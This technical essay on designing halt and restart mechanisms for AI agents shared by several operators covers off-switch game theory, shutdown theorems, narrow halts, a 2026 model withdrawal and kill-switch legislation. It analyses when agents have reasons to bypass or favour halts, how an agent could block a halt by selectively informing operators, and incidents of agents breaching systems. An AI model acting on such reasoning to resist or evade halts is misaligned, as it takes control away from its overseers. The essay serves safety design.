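An agent that learns more about its operators has a smaller σ², so it defers less. This is worrying in a safety mechanism, because operators would expect an agent that knows them better to be safer.

### Why two operators break the argument

Even perfectly rational operators can give the agent a reason to bypass a halt if they want different things. Suppose an action is worth −1 to operator A and +4 to operator B, any one operator may halt the agent, and the agent maximises the operators' average benefit. If the agent waits, A halts it and everyone gets 0. If it bypasses the halt, the average is (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5, so the agent prefers to bypass it.

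This example is only an illustration, but the question remains open in the published work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed adding a second human as future research, and ten years later Agrawal and colleagues listed settings with several operators as future research too.

Making the agent less certain doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth −1 to A and +4 to B, and a 30% chance that it is worth −8 to A and +4 to B. The averages across A and B are 1.5 and −2, so acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.45. Knowing which case holds would be useful to the agent, but it can't find out by waiting, because A orders a halt in both. A halt is evidence only that the action is bad for A, whereas in the original game it was evidence that the action was bad by the agent's own standard.

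A stricter halt rule can create the opposite problem. Suppose both operators must agree to a halt, and the action is worth +1 to A and −4 to B. B wants a halt but A doesn't, so if the agent waits for their decision, the action goes ahead and the average payoff is −1.5. The agent would rather switch itself off, even though the operators' rule doesn't require a halt. In general, the agent has a reason to resist or favour a halt whenever the halt rule and the agent's goal weigh the operators' interests differently.

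If B could pay A 2 units, the action in the first example would be worth +1 to A and +2 to B, and nobody would want to halt it. Such payments are a sensible way to settle planned work, but there is no time to negotiate them during an emergency.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a related problem in a single person with two competing aims. If researchers force that person to choose between options that aren't comparable, the choices will vary from day to day. An agent that learns from these choices will conclude that the person is unreliable and will have less reason to defer. The same could happen when a model receives three teams' messages as if they came from one "user", because the teams' disagreements would look like one person's inconsistency.

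Their remedy is to keep the aims separate and treat one option as better only if it is better for every aim. Under this rule, −1 for A and +4 for B is neither better nor worse than 0 for both. The agent has no reason to bypass A's halt, but it has no reason to wait for one either, so the builder still has to make waiting the default.

### When the agent and the operator know different things

An agent may not fully defer to rational people who share its goal if each side has information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The deletion code is either legacy or modern, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is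 worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best plan is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best plan for both, the agent bypasses the human half of the time.

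If the agent could tell the human which code it had, the human could make the right choice in every case, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. In some games, however, giving the human only some of the missing information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the agent defer less. An agent that sees everything the human sees never needs to defer.

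A shared agent is likely to have information that any one of its operators lacks. The maintenance agent, for example, reads all three teams' logs, while each team mainly watches its own tables. An operator who must approve an action should therefore see all the information the agent is using, preferably in a form the agent didn't write.

### When several agents share one overseer

Agents that would wait for approval when working alone may stop waiting when working together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The manager knows the true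 values but makes mistakes, with β = 1.

With the other campaign cancelled, each agent slightly prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. But if the second agent launches its campaign without asking, the first agent expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because the manager might allow only the campaign that it thinks is bad. So it launches, and the second agent reasons the same way. The only stable outcome, in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, is that both bypass the manager.

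The agents in this example started close to the threshold of 0.5, so a small change was enough to alter their choices. The problem also depends on the manager making mistakes, because a manager who always picked the best available option would never make waiting worse than acting. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agents that back up unrelated databases roughly meet this condition, but agents that compete for one budget or for the same table don't. Testing each sub-agent separately is therefore not enough to show that a group of them will accept a halt.

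### How hard is indifference?

An agent might be designed not to care whether it is halted, but *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest this is difficult for a useful agent.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. Most of the theorem's six conditions are ordinary requirements for sensible choice, such as preferring a higher chance of a better result. The most debatable is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button for its own sake.

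The second theorem shows that such preferences will be common. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long run. Each run can match at most one run of the other length. The agent can therefore be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so it cares about the button in at least 30.

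The third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. In some cases, a patient agent will accept worse results now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This trade-off is uncomfortable because agents have to be patient to be useful.

Thorstad accepts the first theorem's mathematics but doubts that it shows agents would resist an actual request to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, yet drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer to keep running when nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer to stop once somebody has, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to tamper with the shutdown button after a request. Thorstad argues that anyone who concludes that agents would resist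 must assume they will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and must defend that assumption.

A defender of Thornley can reply that an agent may disable the button before anyone asks it to stop, so the request would come too late to change its preferences. Thorstad can answer that an agent that cares about people's wishes would foresee that they might want the button. This seems right for an agent that cares enough, but it brings back the problem of making it care about the right things.

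Thorstad's argument is also weaker for shared agents. A halt request from operator A is good evidence that continuing would harm A, but the agent may still expect continuing to benefit the operators as a group. Thorstad discusses whether agents would cause an existential catastrophe after a warning, but an agent considerate enough to avoid that could still do lesser damage, such as deleting a customer table.

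Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, and would choose at random between lengths. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful. Given two lengths, it would choose the shorter run half of the time, no matter how much more reward the longer one offered. But a shared agent should not extend its own running time anyway, because the operators control its permit. The loss would matter mainly where the agent may legitimately choose how long a job takes, as when it chooses between a quick repair and a thorough one.

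### Ranking halts above everything else

A more direct approach is to make the agent value obeying a halt more than any amount of reward for its task. This violates Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering, so the first theorem no longer applies. Thornley objects that nobody could be confident that training had made the aversion to tampering general and strong enough.

Benavoli and colleagues show that no finite bonus for obeying a halt is safe if the agent's other rewards can add up without limit. If obeying is worth 100 and each further job is worth 3, the agent gains more by disobeying as soon as it expects to finish 34 more jobs. A bigger bonus only raises that number. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every job available to the agent while it is obeying its instructions would have infinite value, so it couldn't tell a good job from a bad one.

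One proposal is to rank the agent's options lexicographically, comparing them by obedience first and by task value only if they tie. The obedience criterion rewards running when told to run as well as stopping when told to stop, so the agent has no reason to seek a halt.

A strict ranking can have strange effects when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rank is the chance of obeying future halts, the agent would give up any amount of work to raise that chance by a billionth, and might spend all day checking the halt channel. The top rank should therefore cover only what the agent does once a halt has arrived and forbid tampering with the channel.

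Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights but caps the value of the task. The agent has five values, in this order: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. If the task is worth between −B and B, and an irreversible step costs at least c on the fourth value, the weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

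α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

With B = 10 and c = 0.5, for example, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are enough. Nayebi proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. It maximises the value of its task only after meeting these conditions. This holds even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the agent. The agent loses as much by switching itself off without being asked as by acting without approval, so it has no reason to favour a halt either. It would also wait in the example with A and B, because by bypassing A it would lose 146 on the first value and gain only 1.5 on the last.

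Nayebi extends the theorem to jobs with many steps, but under very restrictive conditions. Every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total weight, where γ is the value the agent gives a reward one step later, as a fraction of its value now. The margin for the fourth value is at most α₄, and the total weight is more than 4.5α₄, so 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1 and γ must be less than 0.1. Such an agent values a reward nine steps away at less than a billionth of its full value, so it would have almost no incentive to finish a ten-step migration.

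The restriction is justified because a more patient agent might disobey once to keep running and collect more reward later, including reward for waiting for approval. This is much like the trade-off in Thornley's third theorem.

The theorem also allows for errors in learning the values and in planning, and bounds the probability of a failure over T steps. But the bound multiplies those errors by the T-term sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which is over a billion when γ is below 0.1 and T is ten. The single-decision theorem is useful support for the ranking, but the multi-step version is far from giving a useful bound over a maintenance agent's working day.

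Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one a hacker has modified, will ever break these rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In practice, the main difficulty is measuring honesty and irreversible effects accurately. Nayebi notes that existing measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens but not for agents that use tools for hours. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their ranking into a real system.

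### Whose halt comes first?

Both proposals assume one human. With several operators, "obey the human" could mean different things. If the agent's top-ranked goal is to obey every operator, it can't satisfy that goal when A orders a halt and B orders it to continue. If A's orders rank above B's, A has sole authority whenever they disagree. If the agent must obey a halt from anyone, the result is the any-one rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the choice of whose interests take precedence as partly a question of governance, which technical work alone can't settle.

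The top rank should therefore protect any halt that is valid under the operators' agreed rule, whoever ordered it. The conventional software can check the signatures, apply the rule and give the agent a single answer, halt or no halt. The agent then has to weigh A against B only in routine work, and the operators can change their halt rule without retraining the agent.

In the example with −1 and +4, the agent obeys A, so the group loses an average benefit of 1.5. The operators accept such losses when they choose a rule that lets one of them stop the agent. If the losses become too large, the operators should change the rule, and the agent should not make exceptions to it.

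An agent that obeys valid halts can still try to influence whether a halt becomes valid. Under a k-of-n rule, it can prevent a halt by persuading n − k + 1 operators not to order one. With three operators, it must persuade all three under the any-one rule, two under two-of-three, and one under unanimity. It could do this without lying, by telling B about the evening of repair work but not about A's missing rows. Nayebi's truthfulness value penalises false statements but not selective ones. The agent should therefore answer operators' questions about a proposed halt, give all of them the same answers, and not argue for or against the halt.

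## How much to stop, and how to restart

So far, a halt has stopped the whole maintenance agent, even when only one team's job was doing damage. A halt can also cover only part of an agent, or much more than one agent.

| Scope | What stops |
|---|---|
| One action | A single step, such as deleting one table |
| One operator's work | Every job that team A has running or waiting |
| One agent | All three teams' jobs, including any that sub-agents are doing |
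| All copies of a model | Every agent, in every company, that depends on the model |

Some products already let operators choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account.

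Halting every copy of a model is fairly easy if one company runs them all on its own servers, but close to impossible once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves. In an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested data-centre chips that stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. This would work only on chips built with this feature.

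### What a narrow halt needs

To halt only A's work, the software must be able to identify it. If each team's jobs run under a separate account, the program that carries out the agent's actions can revoke A's account without stopping the other teams' work. Revoking a single database account that the agent uses for all three teams would stop all their work.

The agent's notes need the same separation. Suppose the agent wrongly concluded during A's job that tables ending in "_old" are safe to delete, and wrote this down. If all the teams share the notes, the agent can repeat the mistake in B's next job while A's work is halted. Separate queues let the program hold A's waiting jobs without disturbing anyone else's.

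The program should keep a list of the halts in force, with the scope of each and the operator who ordered it, and start an action only if no halt on the list covers it. A single on/off flag isn't enough, because operators A and B may halt the agent for different reasons, and B's halt has to stay in force after A fixes its problem and clears its own.

A narrow halt can take longer than a full one, which ends every running action within 20 seconds. In a narrow halt of A's job, C's job keeps running and may hold a lock needed to clean up A's job. The program should then halt C's job too, because a halt must never wait for routine work.

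A narrow halt can also stop working without anyone disabling it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which AI agents plan delivery routes, check them and dispatch vehicles. At first, a supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes into it. Then the checking agents learn to keep old routes for reuse, so vehicles keep entering a region after the supervisor closes it. Every agent stays within its permissions and routine deliveries look fine, so nobody notices the problem until the supervisor next tries to close a region.

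Han and Boyle count a narrow intervention J as feasible if

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u.

Risk is the worst-case chance that the forbidden effect still happens, and Service is the useful work that continues. Somebody has to choose ε, the maximum risk, and u, the minimum service. A total shutdown satisfies any limit on risk but fails any service requirement above zero. As the agents learn, they can reach a point where no intervention meets both conditions, and only a total shutdown is left.

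In the example, the remedy is a gate at the last step, which dispatches a vehicle only with a current authorisation for its region. For the maintenance agent, the database would equivalently refuse every request made under A's account. Closing A's queue would be weaker, because a scheduler or a sub-agent might still start A's jobs.

When team A's job becomes dangerous, every team's jobs should stop if the cause may be something the teams share. If A asked for the wrong deletion, B's and C's jobs are safe. But if the language model misread a clear request, or an attacker has altered the agent's notes, any team's next job could go wrong. Shared data can also put other jobs at risk, since C's job may be reading a table that A's job has half changed.

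Operators seldom know the cause in the first minute. Let p be the chance that the danger extends beyond A's work, H the harm it would do to the other teams during an investigation, and E the cost of stopping their work meanwhile. Halting everyone is better when

pH > E.

If the teams use the agent equally, halting it for an hour delays about three of B's and C's jobs. Even a 1% chance of losing their customer records would usually justify that delay. The teams can narrow the halt once they know more.

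OpenAI adopted a similar default after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The principle is good, but 30 minutes is a long time when an agent can delete a database table in seconds.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

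In June 2026, the US government ordered a fairly narrow halt that led to a very broad one. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive that arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

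Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. He recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived (Willison, 2026). The error message suggested using an older model, Opus 4.8.

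Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In over 99% of cases, it blocked the technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards that had led to the order, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests than before.

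Anthropic disputed the need for the halt. It found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished, so outsiders can't properly judge whether the halt was justified.

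A system can halt one part of its work only if it already distinguishes that part from the rest. If the maintenance agent's software doesn't record which team each action serves, the only way to stop team A's work is to stop everything the agent is doing.

The case also shows that somebody who isn't one of an agent's operators can halt it. If the three teams' agent had been running on Fable 5 that evening, its model would have become unavailable in the middle of a job. The program that runs the model must be able to reach the safe state without it. The teams should also decide beforehand whether the agent may continue with a different model, which might misread the half-finished job.

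### Graded halts

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would give such orders a firmer legal basis. Lieu's office complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also require the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, restricting one capability, or moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

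Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the text is less strict. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, though the department wouldn't have to try milder measures first. This is sensible, because trying them one at a time could use up the time that a halt is supposed to save.

The department could issue an order only after a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A way around a model's safeguards that caused no publicly known harm probably wouldn't qualify, so the bill might not have authorised the June order. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased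 model, and that the bill excludes structured testing.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to court. The bill sets no conditions for resuming operation. In late November 2026, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

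A government that orders a halt also has to know whom to contact. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers where someone could intervene, from chips and data centres to the networks and software that let an AI system act. Whoever controls the switch at each of these points may not be the system's developer or owner.

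Measures at any of these levels can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will end the incident. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a malicious customer, but stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment may require several broad measures at once.

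For the maintenance agent, a database administrator can revoke A's account, the company's network staff can disconnect the agent, and the cloud provider can switch off its machine. The teams should keep a list of these people and how to reach them at night. The broader measures should usually come last, because the agent can't clean up unfinished work once its machine is off.

Software can apply much finer measures to individual actions. Tallam proposes six kinds of interruption:

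| Interruption | Effect | Example for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition holds or a time limit passes | A deletion waits while the program rechecks A's permission |
| Escalate | A person or a higher authority decides | A engineer must approve the deletion |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | A's job may read tables but not change them |
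| Modify | The software changes the action before it runs | The program limits the deletion to A's own rows |
| Defer | The action waits for an event, with a deadline | A server switch waits for a backup to finish |
| Rollback | The software returns to an earlier point and undoes what followed | The program restores the rows that the job deleted |

Tallam argues that these six interventions are all that an agent in practical use needs. They are useful while damage is only a possibility. But a pause with a time limit would be dangerous in an emergency, because the agent would resume if nobody answered. An emergency halt is therefore a pause with no time limit, and only an authorised restart can end it.

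### Why an abrupt halt can do harm

A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the order of shutdown in advance, and trained staff and automatic systems carry it out. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

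When a train stops, the danger is to other trains. Signals let only one train at a time into each stretch of track, so stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to the nearest signal box if that was closer, laying small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. Later crews could clip a wire across the rails, which made the signalling system treat the section as occupied and turn its signals to danger. A halted agent needs a similar safeguard, so the program should mark a half-moved table as incomplete to keep other software from using it.

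The safe state also has to last without anyone's help. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec with too few hand brakes set to hold it, so it depended partly on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

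An agent could create a similar situation, in which halting it causes damage. Suppose it has been postponing the automatic deletion of an old database copy by one day, every day. After a halt, nobody postpones the deletion, and the system deletes the copy the next night.

A database migration raises all of these problems. Suppose the agent is moving A's customer table to a new machine in batches. If it deletes each batch from the old machine right after copying it, a halt leaves part of the table on each machine, and A's applications can't find all their customers on either.

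It is much safer to copy every batch, check the copies, switch the applications to the new machine, and delete the old table only later. The old machine then holds the complete table until the switch, and the new machine holds it afterwards. New registrations during the copying go into the old table, so a halt leaves the copy out of date but loses nothing. The switch is the only step that can't be stopped halfway, and it takes 20 seconds.

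For jobs that have no such order, builders can use what database researchers call a saga, which splits a job into steps and pairs each step with another that undoes it. Tallam proposes that the software classify actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and require explicit permission for irreversible ones, such as sending an email.

A job's changes are harder to undo once other work has followed them. If operator B's job has already used rows that operator A's job changed, restoring the old rows may break B's work. A halt should therefore include only short, predictable clean-up steps, such as undoing one half-written batch. Anything longer should wait until the operators have reviewed it.

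### Clearing a halt without restarting the agent

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, releasing a machine's emergency stop may allow a restart but must not trigger one. This protects, for example, a mechanic whose hands are still inside the machine when a colleague releases the button.

Clearing a halt and restarting the agent should require separate orders. An engineer might clear a halt only to inspect the state of an agent that had been deleting database rows. If clearing the halt also restarted the agent, it would take the next job from the queue and could be deleting rows again within seconds.

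*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between saving a recovery point and permitting the agent to continue from it. The software grants that permission for a particular starting point and next step, such as retrying an action or returning to an earlier state.

Users of coding agents have had trouble when the state after a stop was unclear. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incident reports, describes a Continue button that led back to the same blocked step, a schedule that kept running past its limit, and an error message for a change that had succeeded. The study recommends confirming each stop with a lasting change of state and showing which actions finished and which the stop cancelled. Operators need that information to know what a restart will do.

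### Who may restart the agent

A mistaken halt usually wastes some time, whereas a mistaken restart can resume the damage. Han and Boyle therefore argue that stopping should need less evidence than restarting. They would let certain restrictions take effect at once, with a review afterwards, but require new evidence and independent approval to lift them. They offer this as a default for debate and have not tested it. The default seems right for an agent with a good safe state, but less clearly so when people depend on the agent, because waiting to restart it then does harm too.

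Requiring several operators to agree makes a halt slower and less likely, but the same requirement makes a restart safer. With the 30% miss rate used earlier, a dangerous restart would happen 65.7% of the time if any one team could approve it, 21.6% if two of three had to agree, and 2.7% if all three did. But unanimity would let one team keep the agent off indefinitely, so two of three is a reasonable compromise.

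The restart rule also has to fit the halt rule. If any one team may halt the agent, A and C gain little by restarting it while B still objects, because B can immediately halt it again.

The teams can combine this with the rule that one team's halt lasts an hour and a longer halt needs a second team. During the first hour, two teams must agree to a restart, and one of them must be the team that ordered the halt. After that, any two teams can agree to restart the agent. B could still halt it again, since its right to do so shouldn't lapse. If B did this every hour without good reason, the other teams would see it in the log and would have to settle the matter with B directly.

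Aviation offers a useful model for what the teams should require before they agree. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Each aircraft could fly again once it had the required corrections. Perez points out that the order set no date for the aircraft's return and didn't require the accident investigation to finish first. The three teams could similarly ask for evidence that the same damage can't happen again, without waiting to learn exactly why a language model made its mistake. They can't take a rule from AI law, because none of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

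### Restarting after B halts A's job

Suppose that at 2 pm, while the agent is moving A's customer table, B notices rows disappearing from its orders table. B can't tell which job is responsible, so it halts the whole agent. By then the agent has copied 120 of 200 batches. Within 26 seconds, the program undoes the half-written batch 121, releases the locks and marks the new copy as incomplete. A's applications keep using the old machine.

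The halt must also withdraw the agent's unanswered questions. A's screen may still show a request to approve deleting a temporary table. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software around AI agents, warns that a late click on "Allow" can run the step even after a stop. The software must also tell the model accurately what happened to the request. If it reports the withdrawn request as "denied, do not retry", the model may later act as though A had refused.

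By 2:40, B has traced the problem to a clean-up step in A's migration script, which matches some of B's rows as well as A's. The fault is in the script, so C's work is safe. B and C agree to restart the agent for themselves, and the program replaces the full halt with one that covers only A's work. B then restores its missing rows from the database's log.

During an hour's halt, an average of 4.8 jobs build up in the queue, or 48 minutes of work. The agent normally has only 12 spare minutes an hour, so it needs about four hours to catch up. An agent that has just gone wrong would therefore restart under an unusually heavy load. It is better to start with one harmless job, such as C's backup, and check the result before releasing the rest.

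Some of the waiting requests may no longer make sense. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, doesn't automatically resubmit requests that it rejected during a suspension; the sender has to confirm them. It also rechecks identities and permissions before work resumes. The three teams could leave their requests in the queue if each team confirms its own before they run. C probably still wants its backup, but B may have asked the agent that morning to delete a log that B now needs as evidence.

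Old approvals are riskier than old requests because they let the agent act without asking again. At 1 pm, A gave the agent approval to delete the old customer table once the migration finished, assuming that the script was correct. Han and Boyle would reject every approval issued before the restriction but let the agents keep what they have learned. The program can enforce this with the rising numbers it uses for takeovers. Each restart gets a new number, and the database rejects any action or approval with an old one.

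At 4 pm, A has corrected its script, and B agrees to let the migration resume. The software now has to avoid repeating finished work. Some frameworks rerun a whole step when they resume. Khan found that the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated actions completed before a pause, while three other frameworks kept the completed work. Repeating an action can be harmless, as when a second copy of a batch replaces the first, but it can also charge a customer twice.

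Each action should carry a unique number, and the system that receives it should reject any action whose number it has already processed. If a halt comes before the reply, the program can look up the number in the database's records to find out whether the action happened.

A's customers have been using the old table for two hours, so before continuing from batch 121, the agent compares the 120 copied batches with the old table and recopies those that have changed. Then it copies the remaining 80, checks them and switches A's applications to the new machine. It keeps the old table until A approves the deletion again.
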